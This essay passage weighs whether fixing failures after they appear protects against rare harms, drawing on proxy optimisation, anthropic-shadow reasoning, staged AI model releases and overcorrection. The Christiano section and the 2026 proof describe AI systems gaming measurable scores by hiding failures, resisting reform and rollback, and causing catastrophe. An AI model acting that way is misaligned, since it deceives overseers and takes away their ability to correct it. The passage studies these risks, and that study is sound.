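Regular correction can prevent this. If people keep changing the score to cover the goods that matter most at the time, the total rises until those goods are in balance. This requires a machine that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from changing the score. People in the model can also see the level of every good, including those the score omits. In practice, people may be able to see how diverse a website's content is, but they usually can't see how well protected they are against a rare harm.

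Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that maximising an incomplete score doesn't always do damage. In one of his examples, happiness (x) and beauty (y) are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Someone who starts with 2 of each and maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty, which is slightly better than the original total of 4. Someone who starts with 3 of each and does the same falls from a total of 6 to about 4.25. A well-protected plant is more like the second person, because it has more protection to lose.

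### Why Christiano expects correction to stop working

The AI researcher Paul Christiano grants in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people will fix flawed measures "for a while". But he worries that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing *reported* crime, than goals that they can't, such as preventing crime. A police force judged by the number of complaints could lower that number by preventing crimes, or by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining.

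At first, people would notice the problem and improve the score. But as automated systems take over more of the economy, Christiano expects improving the score to become too complicated for people, who would then hand the job to machines that also pursue something measurable. Eventually those systems would work against any large reform, because it would interfere with their goals. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

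Fixing small failures could also remove the evidence for stronger precautions. Christiano thinks governments may not pay for expensive precautions until they get a clear warning, but that if developers fix small failures promptly, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". This resembles the preparedness paradox, because the fixes would make a large failure look less likely than it is.

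In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano added that people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes. By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the machines, would oppose a rollback.

Christiano's 2019 post describes what failure would look like, but he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that halfway states between success and failure would not last. He argued that if people had AI that did roughly what they intended, they would use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as news feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

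More recent work has not settled the dispute. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed score have been harmless and that developers can typically change the score. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed score based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. For example, an incompetent coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone black out the grid. Harmless failures by weak systems may therefore be a poor guide to what stronger ones will do. But the proof applies only if the score stays fixed, and the optimists expect people to change it.

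Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is similarly positive about today's language models and worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one of the easier possibilities he considers is that developers will only need to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect.

### What correction needs when the neglected good is protection

If people rely on correction to maintain a preventive measure, four things have to be true:

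1. Losing the protection causes harm that people can see.
2. The harm appears while there is still time to act.
3. People trace it to the lost protection.
4. They can reverse the loss.

| Case | Visible harm? | In time? | Traced? | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries stop vaccinating against whooping cough | Yes | Within a few years | Yes, though some doctors disagreed at first | Yes, except for those who died |
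| Industry releases CFCs | At first, only to scientists with instruments | Narrowly | Yes, chemists had predicted the damage | Over several decades |
| A plant removes one of two safety barriers | Usually none for years | Often not before the first accident | Perhaps, after an investigation | The removal is, the accident is not |

Fixing the visible failure did eventually restore protection against whooping cough. Japan had an epidemic within five years of the fall in vaccination, and a better vaccine brought cases down again, but people died in the meantime. Visible harm also doesn't guarantee a quick response. Sweden, for example, did not resume general vaccination until 1996, 17 years after it stopped.

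Fixing a visible failure worked for the ozone layer only because scientists were already monitoring it. British researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, after nearly thirty years of routine measurements that must often have seemed pointless. If governments had waited for a rise in skin cancer, which can take decades to develop, far more CFCs would have built up in the air, where some of them last for about a century. Even with the ban, Antarctic ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

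Fixing visible failures is usually not enough when a plant has removed its second safety barrier. The plant will probably run for years without an accident, and it has no near misses to learn from, because any event that the second barrier would have caught is now an accident.

Removing a safeguard can lose money overall even if it is restored immediately after a failure. If the plant restores the barrier straight after its first accident, it will on average have saved ten years of upkeep, or about $2 million. An accident costing $10 million would still leave it $8 million worse off, even though everyone noticed and understood the mistake.

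Fixing failures after they appear works best when they are frequent and do little damage, as they were for most small firms in January 2000. When failures are rarer or more damaging, preparation can help. Scheduled tests can reveal a failed barrier before it leads to an accident, and a company that keeps its old equipment for a while can reverse a bad change quickly.

### A harm that leaves no one to observe it

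Fixing failures after they appear can't work if the first one kills everyone. People have to judge such a danger beforehand, from a historical record that can't contain an example of it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record of past catastrophes is misleading. Scientists estimate the risk of giant eruptions and asteroid impacts from the traces of past ones, but if one had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to count it. Survivors will therefore systematically underestimate how often such events occur. For events certain to cause extinction, the authors write that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

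Their main example can be illustrated with 1,000 imaginary planets. Suppose each has a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given period, and life survives one eruption in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on about 50 of the others. Of the 550 planets that still have life, only 50, or one in 11, had an eruption. The true risk is therefore 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

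The philosopher Teruji Thomas objects in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this calculation assumes a high risk from the start. Survivors don't know the risk, and their survival is evidence that it is low. Suppose that 100,000 planets have a 50% risk of an eruption in each period and another 100,000 have a risk of one in 11. After 11 periods, life remains on about 140 of the dangerous planets and about 39,000 of the safer ones. Someone who finds traces of a single eruption in those 11 periods is probably on a safer planet, because that record is about 72 times as likely there, whatever the chance of surviving an eruption.

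On this view the two effects cancel out, and survivors can estimate the risk from the observed frequency, as they would estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth and could have seen it destroyed. She would estimate the risk from the Earth's record in the same way, and he argues that people on Earth should reach the same conclusion because they have essentially the same evidence. He expects one step to be controversial, which depends on how people should reason when the number of observers is a matter of chance.

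The same objection applies to a 2005 argument by Tegmark and Bostrom. They argued that if intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to evolve, any observers will find that their planet has survived that long, so its survival can't show that sterilising events are rare. Teruji Thomas replies that people had to discover how long evolution took, and that this discovery is good evidence of a low risk. By similar reasoning, humanity's survival for 200,000 years is evidence that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is 1 in 100 million rather than 7 in 100,000, favouring the lower figure by a factor of a million.

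His objection seems right for dangers such as eruptions, but it offers little reassurance about new dangers, which have short records or, in the case of AI systems more capable than today's, none. By the rule of three, about 80 years without extinction in a nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 4%. That is an upper limit and not a likely figure, but so short a record can't rule it out.

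### Holding back AI models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Critics called this hype and objected that outsiders could not check the claims and that the warning was good publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

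While few people had the full model, the absence of misuse was weak evidence of how dangerous it was. In August two graduates of Brown University released their own model of about the same size, and from November anyone could download the original. No serious wave of misuse followed. This was much better evidence, and it suggests that the critics were right about this particular model.

The delay may still have been reasonable. In February nobody had much experience with a model like this, and waiting nine months did fairly little harm, although it held up some outside research. OpenAI could not have recalled the model after publishing it, so releasing it in stages let the company look for problems while it could still stop.

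The evidence has other limits. Machine-written spam carries no label, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The result is also weak evidence about stronger models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its newer models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience.

Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair the holes first. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Some critics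 again suspected that the decision was marketing.

This warning is easier to check than the one about GPT-2, because the model found actual faults. Outsiders can examine the ones developers have repaired, and Anthropic published hashes of some reports it was still keeping secret. The faults are good evidence that the hazard was real, but they don't show how many attackers would have exploited them if Anthropic had released the model, or how many will find them with other models anyway.

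If few attacks follow, defenders may have repaired the holes in time, or attackers may have had less use for the model than Anthropic feared. Spies could also be using the holes without anyone noticing. Once anyone can download a model of similar ability, researchers could run a better test by comparing attacks on software whose developers had early access with attacks on similar software whose developers did not.

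### When people correct too much

A dramatic failure can also lead to overcorrection. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the backlash against nuclear power in many countries, which is widely thought to have severely limited its use. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that air pollution from the replacement power, much of it from coal, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year.

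These cases count against any general claim that people protect themselves too little, but they don't show that people respond well to failures they can see. Germans and Americans avoided a danger they had just watched on television and accepted a less visible one in its place. For example, the Germans who died because of the extra coal smoke can't be individually identified.

A frightening attack that used AI could have the same effect. Governments might respond by restricting every model that can find security holes, including those defenders use to repair their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that determined attackers could then train their own tools while defenders went without.

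Over-prevention is also hard to correct by waiting for visible failures, because an unnecessary rule seldom causes one. The burden is usually spread among many people, and a year without accidents looks like proof that the rule works. Aviation regulators were able to relax their limits on twin-engine airliners because they had kept counting engine failures while the limits were in force.
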